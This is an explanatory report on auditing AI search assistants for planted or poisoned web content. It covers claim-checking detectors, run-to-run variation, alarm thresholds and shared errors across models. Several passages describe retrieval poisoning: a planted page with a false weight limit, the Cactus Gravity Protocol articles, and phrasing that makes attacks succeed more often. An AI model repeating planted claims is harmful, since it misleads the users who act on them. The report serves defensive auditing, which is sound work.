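Averaged over the three datasets, MetaQA scored 0.584 and SelfCheckGPT 0.403 on GPT-4o's answers. On answers from the much smaller Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.435 and 0.205. MetaQA caught about half of GPT-4o's errors, and 30% of its flags were wrong. It improves on repeating the same question because a model that keeps giving a wrong answer may still fail to reject the opposite of that answer, but a falsehood the model has firmly learned will pass every check.

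Sok, Luz and Haddam (2025), in *MetaRAG*, adapted the idea to systems that retrieve documents. MetaRAG splits the answer into single claims and writes N synonyms and N antonyms of each. It then asks a model whether the retrieved text supports each statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. With the same penalties p as MetaQA, the score of claim i is

Sᵢ = (1/2N) × (Σ p for its synonyms + Σ p for its antonyms),

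and the score of the whole answer is the highest Sᵢ. Taking the maximum prevents nine good claims from hiding a bad one.

An answer might correctly give 7.5 tonnes but add that the council will lift the limit in March. The notice supports the first claim, which scores 0. It contains no end date, so the verdict on every version of the second claim should be "not sure", which gives that claim a score of exactly 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5, and Sok and colleagues say in one place that a claim is flagged if its score exceeds the threshold and in another that it is flagged if its score reaches it. Under the first rule, the invented March date would not be flagged. An auditor who wants to catch unsupported claims should set the threshold lower. Sok and colleagues suggest 0.3 for sensitive subjects but did not test it.

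The MetaRAG team tested it on 67 answers about 23 internal documents at the car-parts company Forvia. Human annotators had labelled 31 of the answers as containing unsupported material. F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across 26 combinations of models and settings. These figures probably overstate MetaRAG's performance, because the team chose the best settings on the same 67 answers it reported and edited some answers to balance the two classes. It also didn't compare MetaRAG with any other method. The top setting had a mean F1 of 0.91 over five random seeds.

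### Tracing each claim back to the text

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the answer to the retrieved text rather than rewriting the claims. They call this approach retromorphic testing.

1. Split each sentence of the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Divide the retrieved text into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with an overlap of 10.
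3. For each chunk, decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Combine these verdicts. One contradiction outweighs any support, and one supporting chunk outweighs any number of silent ones.
5. Check the claim again against the whole text, using any chunk that supported or contradicted it as a hint about where to look.
6. Flag the answer if the text contradicts or does not support even one claim.

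Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the rules of a free trial. The answer makes three claims: identity verification is not required, verified new users can extend the trial by seven days, and the trial includes priority email support. The source requires verification, so the first claim fails in step 3. The second claim is correct, but its evidence is spread over three sentences. The example uses two-sentence chunks, so no chunk contains all three, and only step 5 establishes that the text supports the claim. The source doesn't mention email support, so the third claim remains unsupported.

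The team compared RT4CHART with other detectors on two corrected versions of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the errors. The original annotators had missed many errors. In the 408 examples in RAGTruth++, a second round of marking found 865 flawed passages, where the first had found 86. The other version, RAGTruth-Enhance, has 2,675 examples. The team adapted MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT to use only the retrieved text.

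| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth++ F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 | not reported |
| Vectara (commercial) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect (trained on marked text) | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.681 |
| MetaQA, adapted | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.182 |
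| SelfCheckGPT, adapted | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 0.286 |

GPT-4o mini, the model RT4CHART uses for its judgements, achieved most of RT4CHART's lead over the older detectors without the six steps. It scored 0.727 when given the answer and the whole text in a single prompt. The steps helped more with locating the errors. On a separate F1 measure of how well the flagged passages matched the marked ones, RT4CHART scored 0.404 and the single prompt 0.081.

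The adapted MetaQA, like MetaRAG, checks synonyms and antonyms against retrieved text, but it scored far below the figures from Forvia. It checks the answer as a whole, so it may miss one bad claim in a long answer, and the datasets are very different. MetaRAG's own results therefore can't be used to predict performance on other material. The labels in RAGTruth-Enhance may also favour RT4CHART somewhat, because a language model chose which of the original labels the team would review.

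To use MetaRAG or RT4CHART on a live assistant, an auditor would have to use the cited pages in place of the retrieved text. Either method would then wrongly flag a claim supported only by a page the assistant read but did not cite.

### A faithful copy of a bad page passes

Suppose an assistant retrieves only the travel site and answers 18 tonnes. MetaRAG finds that the site supports the synonyms and contradicts the antonyms, so it gives the claim a score of 0, the best possible. RT4CHART marks the claim as supported and highlights the sentence that supports it. Both results are correct by the methods' own definitions, because both methods treat the retrieved text as true. They can therefore detect grounding failures but not source-trust failures. Both would have flagged the answer if the assistant had instead given the true limit from its model's memory.

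Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, apply this assumption to laboratory retrieval systems. They altered the systems' documents in 11 ways, such as adding typing errors or splitting passages differently, and tested 28,500 altered versions on five datasets. On average, between 4.9% and 10.2% of the answers violated the expected relation, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. One kind of change inserted a statement that contradicted the true answer, and they expected the system to adopt the new statement or acknowledge the conflict. A system that ignored the false statement and gave the true answer would therefore count as faulty.

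That expectation makes sense for a company manual, where a new version replaces the old one. On the open web, an assistant would meet it by repeating a planted claim. Inserted contradictions caused more violations than any other change, at rates between 11.5% and 27.6%, and an audit for poisoning might count some of those violations as successes.

Kim and colleagues also compared their relations with RAGAS, a set of measures for scoring one answer at a time. Checked against known correct answers, the relations reached an F1 of at least 0.927, compared with 0.570 for the best RAGAS measure. But the team kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the change, so a change in the answer was usually an error. An auditor of live assistants can't assume that the first answer was correct. If an assistant wrongly answers 18 tonnes, then finds the right page after a paraphrase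 and answers 7.5, the relation fails even though the second answer is correct.

Rewording the query can expose a planted page only if it changes how often the assistant retrieves the page, P(R), or how often it uses the claim after retrieving it, P(U | R). Suppose the travel site's author built the page around the phrase "lorry weight limit". An assistant might retrieve it in 60% of runs when the question contains that phrase, and in 10% when the question asks how heavy a lorry can cross. If the assistant uses the figure in 40% of retrievals, 18 tonnes will appear in 24% of answers to the first wording and 4% of answers to the second. Asking for the "official" limit might instead lower P(U | R), by leading the assistant to prefer the council's notice when it has retrieved both pages. If the travel site were the only page about the bridge, the assistant would probably retrieve it for every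 wording, and the wrong answer would stay the same.

Guerra and colleagues found some evidence from live assistants that an attack succeeds more often when the query uses the attacker's vocabulary. They took two phrases from each planted page and worked them into the neutral question about it. Across ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro, the attack then succeeded in 65 of 168 answers (39%), compared with 52 (31%) for the neutral wording. Asking for newer discussions of the topic produced 57 successes (34%). These differences are small, and a larger sample might change them.

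An auditor can use this effect by writing some paraphrases that borrow distinctive phrases from the cited page and others that avoid them. A claim that appears only in answers to the first kind deserves a closer look. The same effect causes a problem when an auditor applies MetaQA's checks to an assistant that searches, because a question like "Is it true that Ostrey Bridge has an 18-tonne limit?" contains the words most likely to retrieve the travel site again.

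### Reading the signals together

The auditor can now classify a claim by whether the assistants agree on it, whether it stays in the answer when the query is reworded, and how many independent origins its supporting pages have. When the assistants disagree, the last two criteria apply only to the claim under investigation. The table leaves out claims that no cited page supports, because those are already grounding failures or answers from memory.

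| Assistants | Under rewording | Origins | Candidate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Stable | One | A true fact that only one body publishes; a planted page in a data void; one error that other sites have copied |
| Agree | Stable | Several | A correct answer; a common misconception; an old figure that many sites still carry; copying that the auditor missed |
| Agree | Unstable | One | A page that ranks well only for certain phrases; a new page that has not yet reached every search system |
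| Agree | Unstable | Several | An ambiguous question; a recent change in the facts; sources that disagree and rank differently for each wording |
| Differ | Stable | One | A bad page that only this assistant retrieves or trusts; a reliable original source that the others missed |
| Differ | Stable | Several | A real dispute between sources; different readings of the question; outdated pages behind one of the answers |
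| Differ | Unstable | One | A planted or weak page competing with better ones; a good page near the bottom of the search results |
| Differ | Unstable | Several | Fast-moving news; a vague question; a model that chooses inconsistently between conflicting pages |

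## False alarms from ordinary variation

Assistants that are working properly often contradict one another and themselves. If ChatGPT and Gemini give different support numbers for Brindle Air, a planted page is only one possible reason. The auditor has to know how much disagreement to expect when nothing is wrong and set the alarm threshold above that level.

### Innocent causes

Many answers change by chance when the same question is repeated. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), researchers asked five search products questions that called for a yes, no or mixed verdict, then asked them again five minutes later. At default settings, the verdict changed on 11% to 27% of questions, depending on the product. Google's AI Overviews first said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said that it does. Three of the products let the researchers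 set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the lowest setting, 9% to 27% of their verdicts still changed.

Changing search results cause some of this variation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran 10,000 queries three times, about five hours apart, on Reddit Answers, an assistant that searches only Reddit. For queries from large communities, two runs of the same query used exactly the same sources 42% of the time, and 90% of those pairs had almost identical answers. When the sources differed, only one of the 8,657 pairs had answers that similar. Nearly all of the variation in Reddit Answers therefore comes from its search.

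Two assistants can get a user's location from different sources. In a separate experiment on 300 questions, *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) found that ChatGPT's API uses only the city an application declares, while Gemini's API uses only the country of the network connection. An auditor in Toronto who tells both that the user is in Boise will compare ChatGPT's answer for Boise with Gemini's answer for Canada. On questions like "best plumber near me", ChatGPT's answers to two identical requests shared 23% of their recommended names, and its answers for two different places shared 4%.

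The user's device can affect which sources appear more than the user's city does. Grossman and colleagues found a source overlap of 0.66 between identical requests to AI Overviews. The overlap fell to 0.64 when they changed the city and to 0.55 when they switched between desktop and phone.

Companies also change their products during an audit. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats*, reported that OpenAI was testing several variations of ChatGPT's search results and display. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Since 8 October, Google has redirected API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The redirect is not visible in the responses, but Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, found it in a changelog. An auditor who compared Gemini 3.7 Flash's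 answers from September and November would have been comparing two different models.

Some questions have several correct answers or depend on taste, so two assistants can recommend different running shoes without either being wrong. Companies also set different rules on when to decline a question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Google's Gemma refused to take a position on abortion in all 900 of its answers, while Mistral's model sometimes took one. The same assistant can also answer a question in one run and refuse it in another. Search Engine World's *You cannot take an AI at its word* describes an informal test in which Meta AI answered a set of health questions and minutes later refused 11 of them, including one about coffee and the heart. The auditor should group refusals separately from "nothing found", because a refusal doesn't show what is on the web.

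### Asking the same question fifty times

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer measured this variation on live assistants. In July 2026 they sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, without logging in and with the location set to Germany or the United States. They ran each of the 1,200 combinations of prompt, assistant and country 50 times, usually within minutes, and collected 60,000 responses. The prompts invited lists, and a language model extracted the listed items in order.

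The first item differed between two runs of the same cell 32% of the time. In 41% of those cases, both lists contained both first items, so the assistant had reordered its list rather than replaced the item.

*Ask Again* compared whole lists using rank-biased overlap (RBO). RBO takes the share of items that two lists have in common in first place, then in the first two places, the first three, and so on, and averages these shares with weights that shrink at each step. Each weight in *Ask Again* was 0.7 times the previous one, so the share for first place had 30% of the weight, the share for the first two places had 21%, and the share for the first three had 14.7%. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Swapping the first two items of a list gives a score of 0.70 against the original, while swapping the second and third gives about 0.90.

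| Assistant | Mean RBO between two runs | Same first item in two runs | Cells in which the first item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.68 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 66% | 81% |
| All three | 0.69 | 68% | 74% |

On average, two runs of one assistant are about as similar as two lists that differ only in the order of their first two items. Unlike Reddit Answers, ChatGPT still varied when its search query and cited domains stayed the same, with a mean rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.82. However, the records of queries and citations may omit pages that ChatGPT read, so its sources may still have differed between runs.

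Individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variance in RBO, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. An auditor therefore can't measure the noise floor on a few sample questions and apply it to the rest. After adjustment for other features, objective prompts scored about 0.22 higher than subjective ones. Prompts the researchers wrote were also more stable than prompts from existing collections, scoring 0.13 to 0.15 higher. An auditor who writes all the questions in a query panel may therefore underestimate how much the answers to ordinary users' questions vary.

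### The engine penalty

Say an auditor asks ChatGPT and Gemini for the best budget airlines, ten times each. ChatGPT's lists score 0.80 against one another on average, Gemini's score 0.60, and a ChatGPT list scores 0.55 against a Gemini list. The engine penalty in *Ask Again* is

P_AB = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB,

where s_AA and s_BB are the average similarities within each assistant and s_AB is the average similarity between them. In this example

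P = ½(0.80 + 0.60) − 0.55 = 0.15.

Agreement between the two assistants is 0.45 below perfect, but agreement between two runs of the same assistant is 0.30 below perfect on average, so switching assistants accounts for only 0.15 of the gap.

In the real data, the engine penalty averaged 0.18, ranging from 0.15 between ChatGPT and Gemini to 0.21 between Gemini and Perplexity. The penalty for switching country was much smaller, averaging at most 0.04 for any assistant. The engine penalty was 0.23 in the quarter of comparisons with the least predictable answers and 0.10 in the quarter with the most predictable ones. It was positive in 94% of all comparisons, so nearly every pair of assistants differs by more than its noise floor, and an alarm for any positive penalty would go off on almost every question.

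The penalty can also be too small to notice when something is wrong. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, derived a formula for questions with two possible answers, as part of their work on medical AI agents. Suppose assistant A gives 18 tonnes for Ostrey Bridge with probability p_A, assistant B does so with probability p_B, and both otherwise give 7.5. The noise floor of each is f = 2p(1 − p), and the expected disagreement between them is

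½(f_A + f_B) + (p_A − p_B)².

If ChatGPT gives 18 tonnes in 20% of its answers and Gemini never does, ChatGPT's noise floor, the rate at which two of its own answers disagree, is 32%, and Gemini's is zero. The two assistants disagree in 20% of pairs. The average noise floor accounts for 16 of those 20 percentage points, leaving only 4 for the difference between the assistants, although a fifth of ChatGPT's users get the wrong limit. Disagreement within the noise floor is therefore not evidence that the answers are sound. An auditor looking for planted claims should compare how often each assistant makes a claim, here 20% against 0%, rather than how similar their answers are overall.

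Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces noise but can also hide errors that appear in only some runs. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took a majority vote over five runs of a bare model, the noise floor fell by 39%. However, a false figure that appears in 20% of answers would win only 6% of five-run votes.

### Close contests and stable opposites

*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) recommends at least seven runs per prompt to track the brands an assistant mentions and eight to track its sources. *Ask Again* tested whether eight runs are also enough to identify the leader, meaning the item an assistant most often puts first. It calls a leader clear if it came first at least 40 percentage points more often than the runner-up, and close if the gap was at most 10 points. Seven in ten cells had a clear leader, and eight runs almost always identified it. When the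 leader was close, eight runs identified it only 51% of the time, and 25 runs identified it 60% of the time.

A small sample reliably shows which airline ChatGPT ranks first most often only when the gap is wide. If ChatGPT puts one airline first in 90% of its answers and another in 10%, the leading airline wins a majority of eight runs more than 99% of the time. If the shares are 52% and 48%, it wins a majority 41% of the time, ties 27% of the time and loses the rest. The auditor would need almost 1,700 runs to identify the leader with 95% probability. When the shares are this close, a different winner from Gemini does not contradict ChatGPT's result, and the auditor should report the percentages for both airlines.

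Running a query more times doesn't remove every innocent difference between assistants. One prompt in *Ask Again* was for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned it and named Chinni Dandu, Bugari and Kabaddi every time. In 14 of the 200 prompts, one assistant never listed an item that another put first in at least 80% of its answers.

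Random generation can't explain such a split, but the split doesn't prove a fault. The Karnataka question asks for only three sports, and the state has more than three, so both lists could be correct. The team measured agreement but did not check whether the answers were right. Stable disagreement is stronger evidence of a fault when only one answer can be true, as with a weight limit.

### Chat window or API, with search on or off

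Auditors may prefer APIs to chat websites because APIs are easier to automate, but the two can give different answers. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant on both. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety), and asked each question three times in each of four conditions, which gave 4,812 responses.

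| Condition | BBQ questions with inconsistent answers | SafetyBench questions with inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| API, search off | 13.1% | 6.4% |
| Website, search off | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| API, search on | 19.2% | 12.8% |
| Website, search on | 21.2% | 8.4% |

Turning search on made the answers less consistent in every test except SafetyBench on the website. It also lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The model could usually answer these questions correctly without searching, so the result may not apply to questions about current facts.

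Answers from the website and the API disagreed more than repeated answers from either. With search on, two API runs disagreed on 12.8% of BBQ questions and two website runs on 14.3%, while a run from each disagreed on 16.3%. The penalty formula gives about 3 percentage points for BBQ and 4 for SafetyBench. The choice of interface had a real effect, but most of the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs. The sources differed far more, with only 4% of the pages cited for a question appearing on both interfaces. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports a similar result from other research, in which the API matched ChatGPT's cited sites more often than its exact pages.

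An auditor who queries ChatGPT through its website and Gemini through an API will mistake some effects of the interface for differences between the assistants. The auditor also needs repeated runs to assess refusals, because three of the four BBQ questions that produced a refusal did so in only one run out of three.

### An alarm rule

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Use the same kind of interface, device and location for every assistant, and record the model version where the product displays it.
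2. Run each question about ten times on each assistant, in mixed order and within a short period.
3. Measure how often each assistant contradicts itself, and how often it makes each claim.
4. For each claim, test whether chance could explain the difference between two assistants.
5. Correct the results for the number of tests.
6. Repeat the flagged questions on a later day, and send those that still differ to a person.

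The test in step 4 can be a simple shuffle. The auditor pools the answers from both assistants and repeatedly divides them at random into two groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differ by at least as much as the assistants did. Suppose ChatGPT gives 18 tonnes in three of eight runs and Gemini in none. A random division puts all three in ChatGPT's group 10% of the time, so eight runs are too few to rule out chance. If ChatGPT gives 18 tonnes in all eight runs and Gemini gives 7.5 in all eight, a shuffle separates the two figures completely only about once in 6,400 tries. *Ask Again* used shuffling to check the effect of country. The penalty for switching country exceeded 0.10 in 42 of 600 combinations of prompt and assistant, and in none after the country labels were shuffled.

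If the auditor has reworded the question, repeating the original wording gives too low a noise floor. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and Wang (2026) found that, on bare models, harmless rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition at temperature zero. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, edits as small as changing "what is" to "what's" lowered the RBO of AI Overviews' source lists from 0.69 to 0.49. The auditor should therefore use several harmless paraphrases to estimate the noise floor for a reworded question.

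A panel of 1,000 questions, each tested at the 5% level, will produce about 50 alarms by chance. Holm's correction limits the probability of even one such alarm by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In Facchini's audit of simulated investment decisions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its successor appeared to differ in how strongly they favoured founders from elite universities, with a p-value of 0.005. Holm's correction for nine tests raised it to 0.040, and correcting for 36 raised it to 0.160, too high to count as a finding.

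With eight runs per assistant on each of 1,000 questions, an audit using Holm's correction could not flag any difference. The smallest p-value would have to be 0.00005 or less, but the cleanest possible split between two sets of eight runs gives 0.00016. Encarnación and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of chance findings among everything flagged. With a limit of 10%, it would flag two such clean splits among 1,000 questions. This limit covers only differences produced by chance, so the Karnataka prompt would still raise an alarm, because the assistants' answers really do differ.

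Repeating the test on a later day helps remove differences caused by a temporary experiment or a brief change in the search results. Schulte and colleagues recommend averaging over two to four weeks to measure a brand's visibility. They found that source overlap was about as low within one day (0.32 to 0.43) as between consecutive days (0.34 to 0.42). Most of the day-to-day change was therefore chance, so extra runs on one day can replace some of the runs on later days.

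A rule that required two weeks of disagreement might miss a planted claim like the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which most assistants picked up within a week. For support numbers and other answers that can cause immediate harm, a person should look at the first alarm.

### Most alarms are false when poisoning is rare

Suppose a panel contains 10,000 questions and planted pages have corrupted the answers to 1% of them. The rule catches 80% of the poisoned questions and raises alarms on 10% of the clean ones. It then produces 80 real alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

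πc / (πc + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of questions that are poisoned, c is the share of those that the rule catches, and f is the share of clean questions that raise alarms. If f falls to 1% and c stays at 80%, there are 99 false alarms and about 45% of alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, the reviewer's work drops from 178 hours to 30.

A stricter threshold would normally miss more poisoned questions as well. The table compares some possible rules, using invented rates.

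| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Poisoned questions missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 80 | 990 | 20 | 7% |
| Strict threshold, same catch rate | 80 | 99 | 20 | 45% |
| Strict threshold, catch rate of 50% | 50 | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| Loose threshold on two days, all false alarms random | 64 | 99 | 36 | 39% |
| Loose threshold on two days, half of false alarms stable | 64 | 521 | 36 | 11% |
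| Loose threshold, then a check of the sources | 72 | 99 | 28 | 42% |

The two-day rules assume that each day's test independently catches 80% of the poisoned questions, so 64% trigger an alarm on both days. Requiring a second alarm removes most random false alarms, but not those caused by stable, innocent differences like the one over Karnataka's sports. If such differences cause half of the false alarms, the second test removes fewer than half of all false alarms, and 16 more poisoned questions are missed.

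The last row shows the effect of also checking whether a claim depends on a single obscure page, assuming that 90% of the real alarms but only 10% of the false ones involve such a claim. This check would remove as many false alarms as the strict threshold in the third row and miss far fewer poisoned questions. An auditor would have to measure these rates, because many true claims also have only one source.

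The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A loose threshold is worth the extra work for questions about support phone numbers, but probably not for questions about folk sports.

### Questions that suit the method

Comparison works best on questions with one short, objective answer that rarely changes and does not depend on the user's location, such as a bridge's weight limit or a company's support number. In the most predictable quarter of the *Ask Again* comparisons, two runs of one assistant scored 0.87 on average and two different assistants scored 0.78, so a large disagreement would stand out. These questions still need repeated runs because even yes-or-no verdicts can change within five minutes.

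The method is much weaker on breaking news, contested political questions, "near me" searches and open-ended recommendations. The weakness on recommendations is serious because sellers have a motive to plant them. Sol Azteca, the restaurant that does not exist, would be hard to notice among the other unfamiliar names in a list that changes from run to run. For recommendations, the auditor should ignore how much the lists differ and look for a name that one assistant keeps recommending, that the others never mention, and that only one page supports.

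## When assistants make the same mistake

If ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude all give the haulier the same wrong weight limit, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. More runs or a lower threshold won't help, because there is no disagreement to detect. How often this happens depends on whether the assistants' errors are independent. Software engineers faced the same question about whether separately written programs fail independently.

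### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Some engineers in the 1980s argued that having two teams write the same program would make testing cheaper, because a tester could accept every result on which the two versions agreed. They assumed that two programs would rarely contain the same fault. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

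Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

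Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 inputs.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented these faults. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

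Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and warned that their result might not extend to others. Regehr's group, for example, never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. Knight and Leveson also counted a joint failure whenever two programs failed on the same input, even if their wrong outputs differed. Comparing the outputs would have caught those cases.

### Two routes to the same wrong answer

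Two assistants can make the same mistake because their models learned the same falsehood in training or because their searches returned the same bad page.

Developers train most models on large parts of the same public web. If Ostrey Bridge had a 17-tonne limit for twenty years, many old pages will give that figure, and several models may have learned it. Assistants that answer without searching could then all answer 17 tonnes.

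Assistants can also make the same mistake without shared training if they rely on the same false sources. Liu and colleagues invented the Cactus Gravity Protocol and planted articles about it. No model could have learned about it in training before then, but eight of ten assistants cited the articles within a week.

Shared search results make this kind of agreement more likely even when each model decides independently whether to use a page. Suppose ChatGPT and Gemini each retrieve the travel site for half of all questions about the bridge, and each uses the site's 18-tonne figure in 40% of those cases. Each then gives the wrong limit in 20% of its answers. If their searches are independent, both give the wrong limit 20% × 20% = 4% of the time. If they use the same search index and always retrieve the site together, both give the wrong limit 50% × 40% × 40% = 8% of the time. Comparing their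 answers then misses twice as many errors, even though each assistant's error rate is still 20%.

An auditor can often tell the two routes apart by asking again with search switched off. If both models still answer 17 tonnes, they probably learned the figure in training. If neither has any information about the bridge, the figure probably came from a page. The test is inconclusive when an old page repeats what the models already learned.

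### The false-agreement rate

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for cases where two models accept the same false claim. It considers two models that each judge a list of claims as true or false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If the models make errors independently, ρ is zero.

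The false-agreement rate FA follows from the definition of correlation. For two yes-or-no events, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities, or FA − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ. Rearranging,

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the overlap due to correlation. The rate has an upper bound,

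FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂),

because two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. Gorbett and colleagues define coverage as the share of the more accurate model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂).

Suppose ChatGPT accepts 10% of false claims and Gemini accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, Gemini accepts 50, and the table shows how many of those ChatGPT accepts too.

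| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Shared errors per 1,000 false claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25 | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50 | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because the two assistants make different numbers of errors. Each assistant's error rate is the same in every row, so an auditor who knew only those rates couldn't tell whether comparing the assistants would expose nearly all of Gemini's errors or none.

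Pairing ChatGPT with a less correlated assistant can produce just as much false agreement if that assistant makes more errors. If the auditor replaced Gemini with an assistant that accepts 15% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with ChatGPT's, false agreement would be 2.6%, slightly higher than the 2.5% in the middle row.

The formula applies to claims that both assistants judge, such as "the limit is 18 tonnes". When assistants write their own answers, they can both be wrong in different ways. If one gives 17 tonnes and the other 18, the comparison still flags the disagreement.

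### Certifying some shared errors without labels

Calculating FA directly requires labels, because the auditor has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They use complement pairs, in which exactly one of the two statements is true. One of their examples pairs the statement that sixty-one is less than seventy-two with the statement that it is greater.

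A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor:

CF = P(both models accept both statements) ≤ FA.

Their worked example has 100 complement pairs. Two models both accept the false statement in ten pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. FA is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%. An auditor without labels can be certain of the six shared errors but cannot identify the other four.

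In those four pairs, at least one model has flipped the pair, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one. Suppose both models say that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and deny that it is smaller. Their answers are consistent, so an auditor who could not do arithmetic could not tell that both were wrong. No amount of unlabelled data removes this problem, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn a shared error into a shared correct answer without changing what the auditor sees.

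By the same reasoning, an auditor without labels can guarantee only that false agreement is no higher than the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. For the text outputs in the experiments, the median of this upper bound ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets, while actual false agreement ranged from 2% to 33%.

The floor usually won't detect errors caused by a planted page. An auditor could ask ChatGPT and Gemini whether Ostrey's limit is above 10 tonnes, and separately whether it is 10 tonnes or less. If both rely on the travel site, they will say yes to the first question and no to the second. Their answers are consistent but wrong, so the floor stays at zero. The floor is better at exposing models that tend to answer yes to everything.

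The guarantee also fails if a pair is badly constructed. If Ostrey Bridge had no weight limit, both statements about it would be false, and if two assistants accepted both, the floor would measure something other than what it is meant to. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from existing datasets, but an auditor would have to write and check new ones.

### Results on 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families, including Llama and Qwen, on five datasets. They measured each model's verdict on a claim by its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and separately with a linear probe. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

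With the usual cut-off of 50% for "Yes", two models' outputs jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many models said yes too readily. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that outputs and probes accepted equally many claims, false agreement fell to 13.3% for outputs, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

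After the same adjustment, the consistency floor certified 30% to 78% of false agreements for outputs and 5% to 77% for probes, depending on the dataset. On three datasets covering reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false. Without labels, the floor certified only that at least 2% to 11% was false.

An auditor might choose models from different companies to avoid shared errors. The researchers tested this idea with two types of probe, one based on the average internal activity for true and false claims (mass-mean) and one fitted by logistic regression.

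| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation for both probes but changed false agreement by less than one percentage point, raising it for one probe and lowering it for the other. The effect is small because about half of false agreement comes from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which a lower correlation does not affect. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. Knowing who made two assistants is therefore a poor guide to how often they err together, so an auditor should measure this for the particular pair.

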